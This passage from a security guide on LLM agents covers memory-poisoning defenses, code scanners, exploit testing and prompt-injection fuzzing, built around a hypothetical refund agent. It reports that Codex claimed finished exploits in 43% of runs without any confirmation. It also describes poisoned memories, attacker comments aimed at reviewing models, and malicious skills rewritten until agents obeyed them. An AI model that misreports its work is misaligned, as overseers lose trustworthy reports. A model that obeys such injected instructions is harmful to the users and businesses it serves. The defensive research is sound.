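At the default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, this is 0.175. The false memories had a lead of 0.32 because they repeated the wording of the questions, so the default ranking made no detectable difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the threshold to 0.544:

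| What the store contained | Correct answers, no trust ranking | Correct answers, stronger trust ranking |
|---|---|---|
| False memories as the only untrusted content | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False memories and harmless untrusted content | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the true answers labeled untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% makes the result look better than it is, because the harmless untrusted content never contained an answer and the agent lost nothing by ignoring it. In the last row, the ranking hid every memory that held a true answer, and the agent nearly always replied that it didn't know. The refund agent would be close to that case, since nearly all its notes come from tickets and have low trust. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may be untrusted, but has not tested the idea.

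Defenses also use resources when nobody is attacking. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four of them on ordinary conversations, using 255 questions and running each setup three times. None detectably reduced accuracy, although the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. The defenses that used a language model increased the number of tokens (units of text) the agent processed by 1.5% to 3.0%, and all four together increased it by 4.5%.

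One defense had a model judge each retrieved memory and drop those it distrusted. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An audit of a sample of 50 drops found that only two were justified. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question. This is more worrying than accuracy alone suggests, since only three of those 26 drops turned a right answer into a wrong one. The model saw neither the question nor the conversation behind the memory, which probably explains many of its mistakes.

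These figures don't show the downsides of a provenance check. Bhowmik's version was meant to block anything that didn't come from the user, but it never blocked anything because the conversations had no origin labels and the program treated unlabeled text as the user's. In a real agent, that default would be a defect, because a memory that lost its label would be trusted more. Bhowmik didn't test any defense that runs just before an action.

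An earlier version of the study reported that the memory-dropping defense lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik found that 2.9 of those points came from running the defense on a different model from the baseline. A team measuring the effect of its own gate should keep everything else the same, including the model.

### Whether strict gates make memory useless

Developers may object that an agent has little use for a memory it can't act on. Karunanidhi's last row supports this, since a store that hides everything untrusted can be nearly useless. The usual reply is that only high-risk actions need a strict check. Xu and colleagues tested this on 150 low-risk uses of memory, such as recalling a fact or continuing a saved task, and the firewall allowed all of them without extra confirmation. In 50 further cases where a high-risk action lacked support, a single confirmation let it run.

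The reply is convincing for the refund agent. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 refunds a month, 30 of them to customers whose card has expired, and 20 of those customers have an account in their settings. Only the other ten have to confirm or add an account. The agent can still use its notes to greet customers in their own language and recall earlier complaints.

The objection is stronger for an assistant that sends email or books travel all day based on what it remembers, because many of its actions are high-risk. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Louck measured how people respond to frequent confirmation requests over months. Some people will approve everything, and others will tell the agent to stop asking, as the scripted users did in the study of coding chores. Fetching values again helps more here than asking the user to confirm them, because it doesn't interrupt anyone.

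The reply also holds only if the shop can tell which actions are high-risk. Several harmless-looking steps can together cause harm, and Xu and colleagues did not test such chains. A gate on actions also can't prevent harm caused by the agent's failure to act. If a note falsely records that Ana's return period has ended, the agent may refuse a valid refund, and no gate will run because no money moves. The shop should have code calculate the return period from the order date, and let customers ask for a person to review any claim the agent rejects.

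## What automated code analysis finds and misses

A reviewer can read the whole refund agent in an afternoon. OpenClaw, the agent that Zhang and colleagues audited, had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files in June 2026, so a reviewer needs a tool that points to the code worth reading. Recall and precision measure how well such a tool works. Recall is the share of real defects that it finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real defects. Both matter, because a tool that flagged every line would have perfect recall but would not narrow down what the reviewer has to read.

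### Three versions of one tool

The tool that turns a customer's receipt into a PDF could look like this:

```
tool receipt_to_pdf(filename):
    command = "make_pdf " + filename
    return run_shell(command)
```

Pattern matching compares code with templates of risky code. One template might be "any call to `run_shell` whose argument isn't a fixed string", and this tool matches it. The method is fast because it doesn't trace where `filename` comes from.

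Taint analysis follows the value instead. The user lists the sources, the sinks and the operations that make a value safe. Here the analysis marks `filename` as tainted because the model supplies it. It then marks `command` because it contains `filename`, and reports a defect when `command` reaches `run_shell`.

The difference shows in two variants of the tool:

```
tool terms_to_pdf(filename):
    filename = "terms.txt"                       # replaces the argument
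    return run_shell("make_pdf " + filename)

tool form_to_pdf(filename):
    if filename not in ALLOWED_FILES:  return "refused"
    return run_shell("make_pdf " + filename)
```

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes three similar tools that a search for dangerous operations can't distinguish. Taint analysis clears `terms_to_pdf` because a constant replaces the tainted value. It clears `form_to_pdf` only if it recognizes the allowlist as a safeguard, and it can't check whether the list contains the right files.

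Analysis of agent code must also identify which functions are tools. The scanner *Agent Audit* recognizes 12 ways that Python frameworks mark a function as a tool. It assigns a starting confidence of 0.90 to findings inside tools and 0.55 to findings in ordinary functions. The higher confidence makes sense because the model supplies a tool's arguments.

The scanner found 40 of the 42 known defects in a benchmark its developers built, and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a widely used general scanner, found 10 and raised no false alarms. But 22 of the defects were exposed credentials or unsafe MCP settings, so the totals only partly measure how well the scanners find defects in tool code.

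*Agent Audit* follows data only within a single function. It would miss the path that let refunds skip approval, because `dispatch` queues the arguments and `nightly_job` takes them out.

The scanner's scoring could also hide a defect. The scanner multiplies a finding's confidence by 0.20 when it detects a safeguard and suppresses any finding below 0.30, so a finding in a tool would fall from 0.90 to 0.18 and go unreported. The recognized safeguards include `isinstance()`, which only checks a value's type. A developer who confirmed that `filename` was text before passing it to a shell would therefore suppress the warning without fixing the defect, unless another factor raised the score.

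### When the data passes through a model

In the refund agent, a ticket's text goes into `messages`, and `model(messages)` returns a tool call. Taint analysis normally traces how inputs affect output through a function's code, but a model call has no such code. The model might copy an account number from the ticket, paraphrase a complaint, or use the ticket only to decide which tool to run.

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two common scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, don't treat a model's reply as a source of tainted data. They therefore miss any data flow that passes through the model. The simplest fix is to treat every reply as tainted. This finds every such flow but also raises many false alarms, because prompts contain a lot of text that never affects a dangerous operation.

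The PRISM system estimates what passes through a language model by comparing each value that the program inserts into a prompt with the model's output. Three language models choose from 25 labels that describe what happened to the value, such as "fragment copy", "translation", "binary decision" or "ignored". PRISM keeps the labels that at least two of them chose.

A value counts as blocked only if all its labels come from a group of four: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused. Everything else counts as reaching the output, even if the model reduced a whole ticket to "yes" or "no". The output $o$ is then tainted if at least one tainted value $p_i$ reaches it:

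$$\mathrm{tainted}(o) \iff \exists i:\ \mathrm{reach}(p_i) \wedge \mathrm{tainted}(p_i)$$

A language model then reads the surrounding code to judge whether the output reaches the dangerous operation.

To test this, three people judged 353 pairs of a prompt value and a dangerous operation, taken from 62 Python files. In 110 pairs, they decided that an attacker who controlled the value could influence the operation. The table includes the $F_1$ score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$. The ranges cover four models:

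| Method | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every pair as a real flow | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a model about the whole path at once | 58.1–69.6% | 39.1–68.2% | 50.0–62.8% |
| PRISM | 69.7–73.5% | 88.2–93.6% | 78.6–81.7% |

PRISM clearly did best, but the first row is an unfairly weak baseline because it ignores both the model and the code after the model call. A scanner could instead treat every reply as tainted and trace whether it reaches a dangerous operation. The experiment did not test this option, which might have come close to PRISM. The labels blocked only 7.0% of the 8,119 prompt values in the full collection. The label "ignored" applied to just 30 of the 353 test pairs, and 26 of those were harmless. There were 243 harmless pairs to clear, so tracing the code probably accounted for most of those that PRISM cleared.

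PRISM also counts a model's refusal as blocking the data, which is risky for a security review because another model might not refuse. In one of the six OpenClaw vulnerabilities that PRISM classified correctly both before and after the fix, the model refused the attack after the patch, and PRISM marked the flow as closed. The labels also describe how the model handled ordinary values, and an attacker can write text that is harder to ignore.

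PRISM is therefore more useful for deciding what to inspect first than for declaring a payment tool safe. The refund agent has so few sinks that a reviewer loses little by treating every argument from the model as tainted.

### Tracing influence in execution logs

Reviewers can also use the program's logs when code is missing. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines a finished run to find which outside content influenced each sensitive tool call. It looks for content that was reworded before it reached a call, changed which tool the agent picked, or stayed in memory until a later session.

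NeuroTaint labels everything the agent reads from outside. When the agent saves some of this content to memory and later retrieves it, the label stays attached. At each sensitive call, NeuroTaint compares the arguments with the labeled content. It searches first for a unique marker it added to the original text, then for shared wording, and finally for similar meaning, measured by embeddings.

If nothing matches, NeuroTaint uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the outside content had been neutral, such as "No relevant information found". If the answer is no, the content influenced the call even though none of it appears in the arguments.

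In Ana's case, the label would pass from the stranger's email to the note "Refund account: 4471". A month later, the account number in the refund call would match the note, which would lead the reviewer back to the email.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow, across 20 agent frameworks. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for an $F_1$ of 0.928. FIDES, an existing system that mostly checks whether a path connects a source to a sink, scored 0.522. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses came from content whose meaning had faded through repeated paraphrasing or storage.

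Some of this lead may come from the test setup. FIDES reported nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests it didn't work there. Without those four, its score would be about 0.58, still far behind NeuroTaint's. NeuroTaint's settings are a bigger concern. It normally required a similarity of 0.60 but used 0.95 for what the study calls "safe-control policies". If those policies belonged to the harmless scenarios, the settings partly revealed which scenarios were harmless. The two systems also scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, although those label unsafe actions instead of information flow.

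A log records only what happened in the runs that produced it. If no refund has failed yet, the log contains nothing about `nightly_job`, however dangerous its code is. Log analysis is most useful for seeing how the model responded to what it read, which source code can't show.

### ClawAudit's test on OpenClaw

General scanners mostly look for mistakes common in websites. Zhang and colleagues tested whether rules written for agents would do better. Their rule set, ClawAudit, has 47 rules for Semgrep, which matches templates against the structure of code, and 30 queries for CodeQL, which turns a program into a searchable database. The rules cover the five trust boundaries described earlier.

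They started with all 602 security advisories that OpenClaw had published between January 31 and May 15, 2026. For each one, they looked for the change that fixed the defect and collected the affected files as they were just before that change. In 130 cases they couldn't recover the fix, and in another 26 the files contained no code that the scanners could read. This left 446 advisories.

The rules came only from the 229 advisories published before April 1. After finishing the rules, Zhang and colleagues ran them once on the other 217. The table shows the share of advisories that each scanner detected:

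| Scanner | Earlier advisories (229) | Held-out advisories (217) |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep with its standard rules | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit added | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL with its standard security queries | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit added | 79.0% | 75.1% |

Adding 47 rules derived from past OpenClaw defects to Semgrep's roughly 2,815 existing rules tripled its recall. The added rules did nearly as well on new advisories as on old ones, so they can detect defects beyond the code they were derived from. But the old and new advisories come from the same project, with the same developers and naming habits, so the test doesn't show how well the rules work on other agents.

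The recall figures also depend on a generous definition of detection. An advisory counted as detected if the scanner reported anything in any file the fix changed. The test included only those files, so a scanner that flagged every file would have scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues chose this definition because a fix often changes code some distance from the defect, and they acknowledge that an unrelated warning in the same file could count as a detection.

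Running the same rules on the repaired files would help, because a rule that still gives the same warning after the fix has probably found something else. The benchmark has no such comparison, so 66.8% and 75.1% are best read as the share of advisories for which the scanner pointed to a relevant file. That is still useful to a reviewer facing thousands of files, and the standard rules did much worse by the same generous definition.

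### Defects with and without a recognizable shape

The gains varied widely between kinds of defect. These figures combine the earlier and held-out advisories, and each cell shows recall before and after adding ClawAudit:

| Defect | Advisories | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a symbolic link out of a folder | 15 | 0% → 87% | 20% → 87% |
| Something changes between check and use | 10 | 10% → 90% | 30% → 90% |
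| Path leads outside the permitted folder | 31 | 16% → 84% | 16% → 81% |
| Command injection | 30 | 43% → 73% | 20% → 80% |
| Caller can bypass authorization | 77 | 23% → 58% | 9% → 81% |
| Caller chooses whose record to use | 10 | 40% → 50% | 0% → 60% |
| Incomplete denylist | 16 | 13% → 38% | 13% → 50% |

The defects near the top follow a recognizable pattern in which a dangerous operation has no check near it. For example, one CodeQL query flags code that joins a folder name to an argument if the argument's name suggests outside input and the function doesn't check the resulting path.

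Rules like this query depend heavily on names. If a developer wrote the original `attach_receipt` in TypeScript, the query could flag an argument called `filename` but would miss one called `receipt`. It also accepts a call to `startsWith` as a check, so it would not flag the faulty first repair of `attach_receipt`, which let `receipts-internal` pass as `receipts`. ClawAudit has a separate Semgrep rule for that mistake, so a reviewer should run the rules together.

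CodeQL did much better than Semgrep on authorization because developers often put the check in a helper function. ClawAudit's Semgrep rules mostly match the code immediately around an operation, whereas its CodeQL queries can detect a call to the helper elsewhere in the same function.

An incomplete denylist has no shape to look for. Suppose a web tool refuses the addresses in this list:

```
BLOCKED = ["localhost", "127.0.0.1", "10.0.0.5"]
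```

The list may be adequate if 10.0.0.5 is the shop's only internal server, but it is dangerously incomplete if the payment database is at 10.0.0.6. A scanner would need an inventory of the shop's servers to determine which is true.

A wrong ownership rule causes the same difficulty. Suppose `issue_refund` lets anyone in the buyer's household request a refund. A scanner that looks for missing ownership checks will report nothing, because the code has a check. Only the shop can decide whether a teenager should be able to refund a parent's order. The expected contract records such decisions, and a scanner rule written from it could check that the code follows them. For example, the rule could report any call to `payments.send` that isn't preceded by a comparison of the order's owner with the logged-in customer.

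### What 3,473 findings cost

The benchmark files were small and known to contain a defect. Zhang and colleagues also ran ClawAudit on the full OpenClaw repository as it stood on June 5, 2026. Semgrep produced 3,473 findings outside the test files, and CodeQL produced 3,756.

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each Semgrep finding, the work takes

$$\frac{3{,}473 \times 5}{60} \approx 289 \text{ hours}$$

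or a little over seven 40-hour weeks. The reviewer would then have to start on CodeQL's findings, some of which would presumably concern the same code.

One reviewer checked 25 findings from each scanner to see how many were real. Six of the 50 (12%), three from each scanner, matched the pattern that the rule was meant to find, but even these had not been proven to be vulnerabilities.

It is tempting to conclude that about 417 of the 3,473 findings are real, but the sample can't support this. It was stratified by rule, which means that the reviewer drew findings from across the different rules instead of picking from the whole pile at random. Some rules produce far more findings than others, and the overall precision has to take this into account:

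$$\text{precision} = \sum_r \frac{N_r}{N}\,p_r$$

Here $N_r$ is the number of findings from rule $r$, $N$ is the total, and $p_r$ is the share of that rule's findings that are real. Suppose one rule produces 900 findings, none of them real, and another produces 100, half of them real. The overall precision is 5%. If you sampled ten findings from each rule, about five of the 20 would be real, or 25%.

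The true rate for OpenClaw may well be below 12%, because all six real findings came from narrow rules, while the rules that fired most often produced none in the sample. The estimate is also imprecise. Even in a simple random sample of 50 findings, six real ones would be consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 24%.

The successful narrow rules targeted specific mistakes, such as comparing only the start of a path, leaving a sandbox off by default, or allowing access by default in an authorization function. The broad rules relied on variable names that suggested outside input, but those variables often held trusted settings. The broad rules also missed checks in helper functions. A reviewer with one day should start with the narrow rules and leave the broad ones until further analysis has filtered their findings.

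Standard taint analysis struggled with a program this large. Of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries, 21 didn't finish within four hours each, including those for command injection and requests to internal addresses, which are both very important for agents. A reviewer should check which queries finished before taking an absence of warnings as a sign that the code is safe.

### Adding context to each finding

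Collecting context before a person looks at a finding can also reduce the work. Cui's system, AgentSecGraph, works backwards from each dangerous operation. It records whether an argument from the agent may influence the operation, whether a possible check is visible, and what the operation could affect. A reviewer could then start with operations that an agent may influence and that have no visible check.

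Cui ran the system on 67 agent repositories with 37,542 source files. In 51 minutes on a laptop, it listed 23,866 dangerous operations. It found a possible link from an input to 41% of them and a possible check for 13%.

The analysis found a link for 84% of the operations that write files but only 11% of those that call external tools, probably because agent frameworks hide many of these connections. A missing link is therefore weak evidence that an operation is safe, and the percentages don't show how many operations are unsafe. The analysis is also mostly local, so it has much the same trouble with `nightly_job` as *Agent Audit*.

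Finding a check doesn't prove that the code is safe either. Such a system could easily count Codewhale's `has_repl_block` as a possible check, even though it let text from a refusal run as code. AgentSecGraph marks these relationships with "may" to show that they are uncertain, and a reviewer still has to compare the check with the contract.

Cui also tried to reproduce some of the behaviors in controlled tests. Of the 22 that could be reproduced, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 didn't qualify as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or the way people used the program. The cases weren't a random sample, so the ratio doesn't apply to the other operations, but they show that a dangerous operation isn't necessarily a defect.

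In a further comparison of nine cases, AgentSecGraph kept 91.1% of the relevant facts, compared with 20.0% for a list of operations alone. The difference mostly reflects the design, since the list leaves out checks. Nobody has yet measured whether the extra facts help reviewers find more defects or finish sooner. The study is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

### Language models as reviewers

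A language model can read the business rules along with the code, so it could in principle catch a wrong ownership rule that a template can't. The evidence so far is mixed.

In the PRISM experiments, Xu and colleagues gave four models the source code, the prompt and an example of the output, and asked whether an attacker's text could reach a particular dangerous operation. GPT-5.5 found 39% of the real flows, Claude Opus 4.8 found 45%, and DeepSeek-v4 found 68%. Newer models may do better, but missing about a third to three fifths of the flows is a poor result for a security review.

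The same four models found 88% to 94% of the flows when used within PRISM, where each only had to trace the code after the model call. Precision also rose slightly. A reviewer who uses a language model might therefore get better results by asking several narrow questions, such as "can this argument reach `payments.send` without passing `gate`?", than by asking it to find all the vulnerabilities at once.

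Models also did well at sorting another tool's findings. Cai and colleagues gave NeuroTaint's 203 findings to several models and asked which flows were unsafe enough to block. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms but also eight of the 187 real flows. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini dismissed the same false alarms but also 61 real flows. For a high-risk action, a person should still review the flows the model dismisses.

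A more elaborate prompt may not improve a model's code review. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review five files from agent projects, mostly code that handles permissions, with two different prompts. One prompt listed four areas to examine and told the model to challenge its own findings. The other briefly asked for all design and security defects. A quality engineer had already listed eight problems in the files for comparison.

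The structured prompt fully identified two of the eight problems and the simple one identified none. But both reviews took place in the same session, so the first could have influenced the second. When Kwon repeated the test in separate sessions and graded the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them, the structured prompt scored 6 out of 24 and the simple one 5 out of 24. In a later test with 184 runs, the model mattered more than the prompt, and the structured prompt did no better than a one-sentence prompt.

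Kwon withdrew the original claim, which makes the report more credible, but the test provides little evidence about finding security defects in particular. The engineer was not an expert programmer, and three of the eight problems concerned the layout or completeness of a document. The models reported nearly 50 issues with each prompt, and most were not on the engineer's list. One was that an approval for a single session was recorded as permanent, which would be a serious defect if correct.

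The structured prompt also listed general topics rather than the conditions each file had to enforce, so the study doesn't show whether giving a model an expected contract would help. That seems worth trying, since a model asked to check that "the order belongs to the logged-in customer" has a specific condition to look for. The contract should come from the task, not the code, as it should for a human reviewer.

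### Hostile instructions in the code under review

A language model that reviews a repository may read text written by an attacker. The shop can presumably trust its own developers, but the repository may also contain third-party packages, tool descriptions and changes proposed by strangers. In a comment above an unsafe payment function, an attacker could claim that another service has already checked the order, or instruct the reviewing model to ignore the file. The attack on Google's Antigravity began with instructions hidden in a downloaded source file.

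If the reviewing model can run commands, such a comment could get it to run harmful ones as well as hide a defect. The model should therefore work on a read-only copy, without credentials or network access. It should also cite the code behind each conclusion so that a person can confirm that a claimed check exists. Repeating the review with comments removed may reveal defects that a comment had hidden, but it also removes honest explanations that the model needs.

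Comments like these don't affect taint analysis, so a conventional scanner is a useful second opinion. But if the scanner takes its settings from the repository, the code's author can control what it reports. *Agent Audit*, for example, can read its configuration from a file called `.agent-audit.yaml`, which can exclude folders and switch off individual rules. The reviewer should supply the settings separately and keep a list of everything those settings exclude.

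## From a suspicious line to a confirmed defect

A scanner's warning or an unmet line in the contract is only a suspicion. Before asking a developer to change payment code, the reviewer should find out whether the missing check can lead to harm, and should claim no more than the evidence supports. In the original refund agent, `nightly_job` pays refunds without calling `gate`. A reviewer could make four claims about this, each stronger than the one before:

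| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check | the contract and the source | `nightly_job` calls `issue_refund` directly. |
| Reachable defect | a path from a real entry point | If no staff member answers an approval request, the refund enters the queue that the job reads. |
| Exploitable defect | a bad value that can arrive and that nothing later stops | A ticket can lead the model to request $5,000, and no code checks the amount after that. |
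| Observed exploit | a run that shows the harmful effect | In a test, a fake payment provider receives an order to pay $5,000. |

An exploit in a test doesn't mean that anyone has attacked the shop, so the report should also state where the exploit took place.

### The threat chain

Weng and colleagues needed a rule for deciding which of their 1,697 contract gaps could do harm. They looked for a threat chain, which is the path a bad value takes from the defect to a harmful effect. A complete chain meets four conditions:

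1. The defect exists in the version under review.
2. A real entry point reaches it.
3. The bad value can come from an attacker's input or from a model error.
4. The code that receives the value acts on it without further checks.

A program may use the same model output in several places, so they checked each use separately. For a gap $g$, let $R(g)$ be the uses of the output it concerns. Let $E(r)$ mean that a rule excludes use $r$ as harmless, and $C_1$ to $C_4$ be the four conditions. Then

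$$\mathrm{exploitable}(g) \iff \exists\, r \in R(g):\ \neg E(r) \wedge C_1(r) \wedge C_2(r) \wedge C_3(r) \wedge C_4(r)$$

One complete chain is enough to confirm a defect. If the refund agent put the amount into both an email and a payment, the payment could still be unsafe even if the email were harmless.

A chain of conditions can be complete without an attacker, as in JARVIS, the agent that invented tool identifiers. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song et al., 2023) describes its design, in which a language model acts as a controller for other AI models. The code doesn't check the controller's choice against the list of candidates (condition 1), and a request can reach this step with an empty list (condition 2). The bad value is an invented identifier (condition 3), and the program acts on it (condition 4).

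The fix is to stop when the candidate list is empty and otherwise reject any choice that is not on it. A filter for hostile text would not have helped, because the input contained none.

### Ruling out harmless findings

Weng and colleagues first applied seven exclusion rules, citing the source lines that justified each exclusion. The examples below apply the same rules to the refund agent:

| Reason for exclusion | Gaps removed | Example |
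|---|---|---|
| The gap arises before the model replies. | 716 | `handle` starts a conversation about an empty ticket. |
| The defect is in a layer that all outputs share. | 30 | `parse` mishandles a reply with two tool calls. |
| A default check limits the value to a safe range. | 165 | The program accepts only languages on a fixed list. |
| An independent check stops the value later. | 138 | The payment provider rejects the refund. |
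| The code is dead or needs a non-default setting. | 84 | A test tool is off in the shop's deployment. |
| The only effect is a crash or a worse answer. | 132 | A malformed reply ends the conversation. |
| Nothing relevant to security uses the value. | 137 | The model gives a reason that no code reads. |

Another five gaps passed these rules but had no complete chain. That left 290 technically exploitable gaps, or 17% of the total.

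Some of these rules suit a study better than a review. A fault in a shared parser may affect every tool, so a reviewer should report it once instead of dropping it. A non-default setting is harmless only if the owner has left it off. A gap that arises before the reply is also worth rechecking if it concerns permissions. Of the 90 gaps in which a program gave the model more authority than it needed, 15 were exploitable.

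Even a gap on this shorter list may be irrelevant to the attack, as some of the path-dependent checks were. For example, if the contract also required a written reason for each refund and the code didn't check for one, the $5,000 refund would pass through that gap too. But if the code did check, a fraudster could easily supply a reason. Enforcing the missing condition would have broken the chain for 48 of the 290 gaps, narrowed it for 66, and made no difference for the other 176.

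The missing condition lay on the chain in 114 cases. These cases group into 60 mechanisms, each of which needs only one fix. Weng and colleagues tried to trigger all 60 and succeeded with 38, which account for 68 of the original gaps, or 4%.

That 4% is a reasonable argument for screening findings before sending them to developers, but a poor one for deleting the rest. The researchers screened the findings by hand, and they report a second, independent review for the contracts but not for this screening. A harmless gap can also become harmful later. If only the payment provider's limit stops a bad refund, the reviewer should record that dependency, because the shop might change providers.

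### Testing the tool without the model

For each mechanism, Weng and colleagues passed the bad value that the chain predicted directly to the program's own code, without a model, and ran the code in sandboxed workspaces. They counted a defense only if it was on by default and also stopped a variant of the bad value.

This kind of test takes little work and usually gives the same result every time. It shows whether the tool would act on the value, regardless of what a particular model might do. To test the retry job, a developer can replace the payment provider with a fake one, make `ask_person` fail, send `dispatch` a $5,000 refund and run `nightly_job`. The test needs no real customer data or payment credentials, and the sandbox should block outgoing connections in case some code still calls the real provider.

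A test that starts at `dispatch` shows that an unapproved refund can reach the `failed_refunds` queue. If the developer put the refund straight into the queue, the test would show only that the job pays whatever is there.

The test must also fail for the right reason. *PoC-Gym* (2026) uses a language model to generate exploits for Java programs, and can require evidence that a run reached the suspected sink, as well as a clean exit and a success message. For the refund agent, the equivalent evidence is a payment recorded by the fake provider, and a "refund complete" line in the agent's log would not be enough.

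An independent check of this kind is especially useful when an AI system does the testing. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Codex look for known vulnerabilities in agent programs and exploit them, while a separate program checked the result. In 92 of 216 runs (43%), Codex reported that it had finished even though the checker had confirmed no exploit.

### What a test with a real model adds

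A direct test assumes the bad value arrives. For 58 of the 60 mechanisms, the value had to come from a model's reply, so Weng and colleagues also tested whether a real model would produce it. They tried wordings until one worked, then repeated it five times. As a control, they sent the same request through a trusted channel, which helps distinguish a model that distrusts the source from one that won't produce the value at all. The other two mechanisms needed no model and triggered every time.

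For 15 of the 22 mechanisms that never triggered, the model or the service hosting it refused to produce the value. Marking these 15 as fixed would be a mistake. All the tests used one model, deepseek-v4-flash, which may not be the default in the agents under test. Another model might refuse more or less often with the same agent code.

Even with the same model, ten failures are weak evidence. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 11% of the time.

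Rewording an attack can also make a large difference to whether it works. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the personal assistant OpenClaw on ten malicious add-on skills from a public registry. With each of three models, the agent followed the hidden instructions in one of the ten. An automated tester then rewrote each skill, with up to 20 runs per skill. After that, the agent followed the instructions in eight skills with GPT-5.2, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and all ten with Kimi-K2.5.

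A reviewer should therefore report a failed model test with its conditions, for example "exploitable in code; no success in ten attempts with this model". The tests by Weng and colleagues show that a mechanism can trigger, but not how often it would in normal use.

### Whether the repair worked

Weng and colleagues wrote the smallest patch they could for each of the 38 triggered mechanisms, then tried to close any remaining routes in a second round. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines. The patches stopped every original exploit and, in 35 cases, a variant as well, but 15 of the patches left some route open.

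Some of the 15 incomplete repairs needed a judgement about meaning that no simple pattern could make. Others relied on a sandbox inside the agent's own process, which gives no firm boundary, or needed infrastructure that a patch couldn't add. In three cases, the remaining risk lay outside the missing condition or the developers had deliberately accepted it.

These results support fixing the tools in code, with some reservations. The same researchers wrote the exploits, the patches and the variants, so another attacker might find a route they missed. For 19 of the mechanisms, they could run the project's existing unit tests without a network, and all passed. There is less evidence that the patches for the other 19 left normal behavior intact.

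### Writing the finding

A developer needs enough detail to reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is. *Antiproof* (2026) asks AI reviewers for a title, a summary, the affected file and line, an explanation, the impact and a way to reproduce the flaw. The path records in AgentXploit also include the entry point and the preconditions, which help when a developer disputes a finding.

An old version of the agent AutoGPT shows why the whole path matters. One of its tools added the owner's GitHub credentials to a repository address supplied by the model, and it accepted any host with an HTTPS address. Liang and colleagues required a finding to name the host that an attacker could choose, the step that added the credentials and the connection that sent them. "Credentials appear in a URL" would be too vague. Knowing the path also helps identify a fix, such as checking the host against an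 allowlist before adding any credentials.

For the retry job, the finding could read as follows:

| Field | Finding |
|---|---|
| Title | The nightly job pays refunds that staff never approved. |
| Location | the `on error` branch of `dispatch`, and `nightly_job` |
| Path | ticket → `handle` → `dispatch` → `gate` → `ask_person` fails → `failed_refunds` → `nightly_job` → `issue_refund` → `payments.send` |
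| Preconditions | Someone can file a ticket. The model requests a refund that needs approval. Nobody answers within an hour. The scheduler runs the job. |
| Effect | The shop pays the refund without approval, to whatever account the model supplied. The code sets no maximum. |
| Severity | high |
| Evidence | A direct test without the model sent $5,000 to a fake provider. Nobody has tested the path with the model. |
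| Repair | Call `gate` inside `issue_refund`. Return a refund to the queue if nobody answers. |
| Still open | The fraud check fails open, and a retry may pay the same refund twice. |

This flaw would score about 6.5 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard severity scale from 0 to 10, if the attack counts as easy, or about 5.3 if the reviewer treats the model's possible refusal as an obstacle. Both scores are medium, mainly because the flaw doesn't reveal data or stop the service. But CVSS has no field for the amount of money at risk, so a shop that could lose $5,000 overnight has good reason to rate the flaw high, as long as the report explains why.

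A defect's position can also help rank findings. Weng and colleagues rated 9 of their 60 mechanisms critical, 21 high, 26 medium and 4 low. All nine critical ones occurred where the model's output decided what ran next, became program data or ran as code.

The finding should come with a regression test, which fails on the old code and passes once the repair is in place:

```
for amount, score in [(5000, 0.1), (90, 0.9)]:     # both need approval
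    reset_test_shop()                              # uses a fake payment provider
    risk_service.replace_with(score)
    ask_person.replace_with(raise_error)           # nobody answers
    dispatch(refund_call("ana", "7203", amount))
    nightly_job()
    assert payments.count == 0

    ask_person.replace_with(ALLOW)                 # staff approve it later
    nightly_job()
    assert payments.count == 1
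```

The $90 refund variant needs approval because of its fraud score, so it would catch a repair that only compared the amount with $100 inside the job. The last three lines catch a repair that loses the refund. In the later version of the agent, which puts unanswered refunds in `held_refunds`, the test would have to run the job for that queue instead.

### What each kind of test reveals

The reviewer found the retry job by reading the source, and the other two approaches could easily have missed it:

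| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source review | The job pays without approval, even if no refund has failed yet. | how often the model requests such refunds |
| Black-box testing | A particular ticket leads to a payment. | the overnight payment, if the tester stops watching when the conversation ends |
| Grey-box fuzzing | An unusual ticket leads to a rare sequence of tool calls. | the job, if the fuzzer records only tool calls made during conversations |

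VeriGrey gives some idea of how much it helps to observe part of the running program. It records which tools the agent calls and in what order. When an injected instruction produces a new sequence of calls, VeriGrey keeps that instruction and creates more variants of it. It also rewrites the instructions so they seem necessary for the user's task.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with a black-box tester on 97 user tasks from AgentDojo, allowing up to 100 runs per task. These are the average shares of the attacker's goals that each method achieved at least once:

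| Model in the agent | Black-box tester | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

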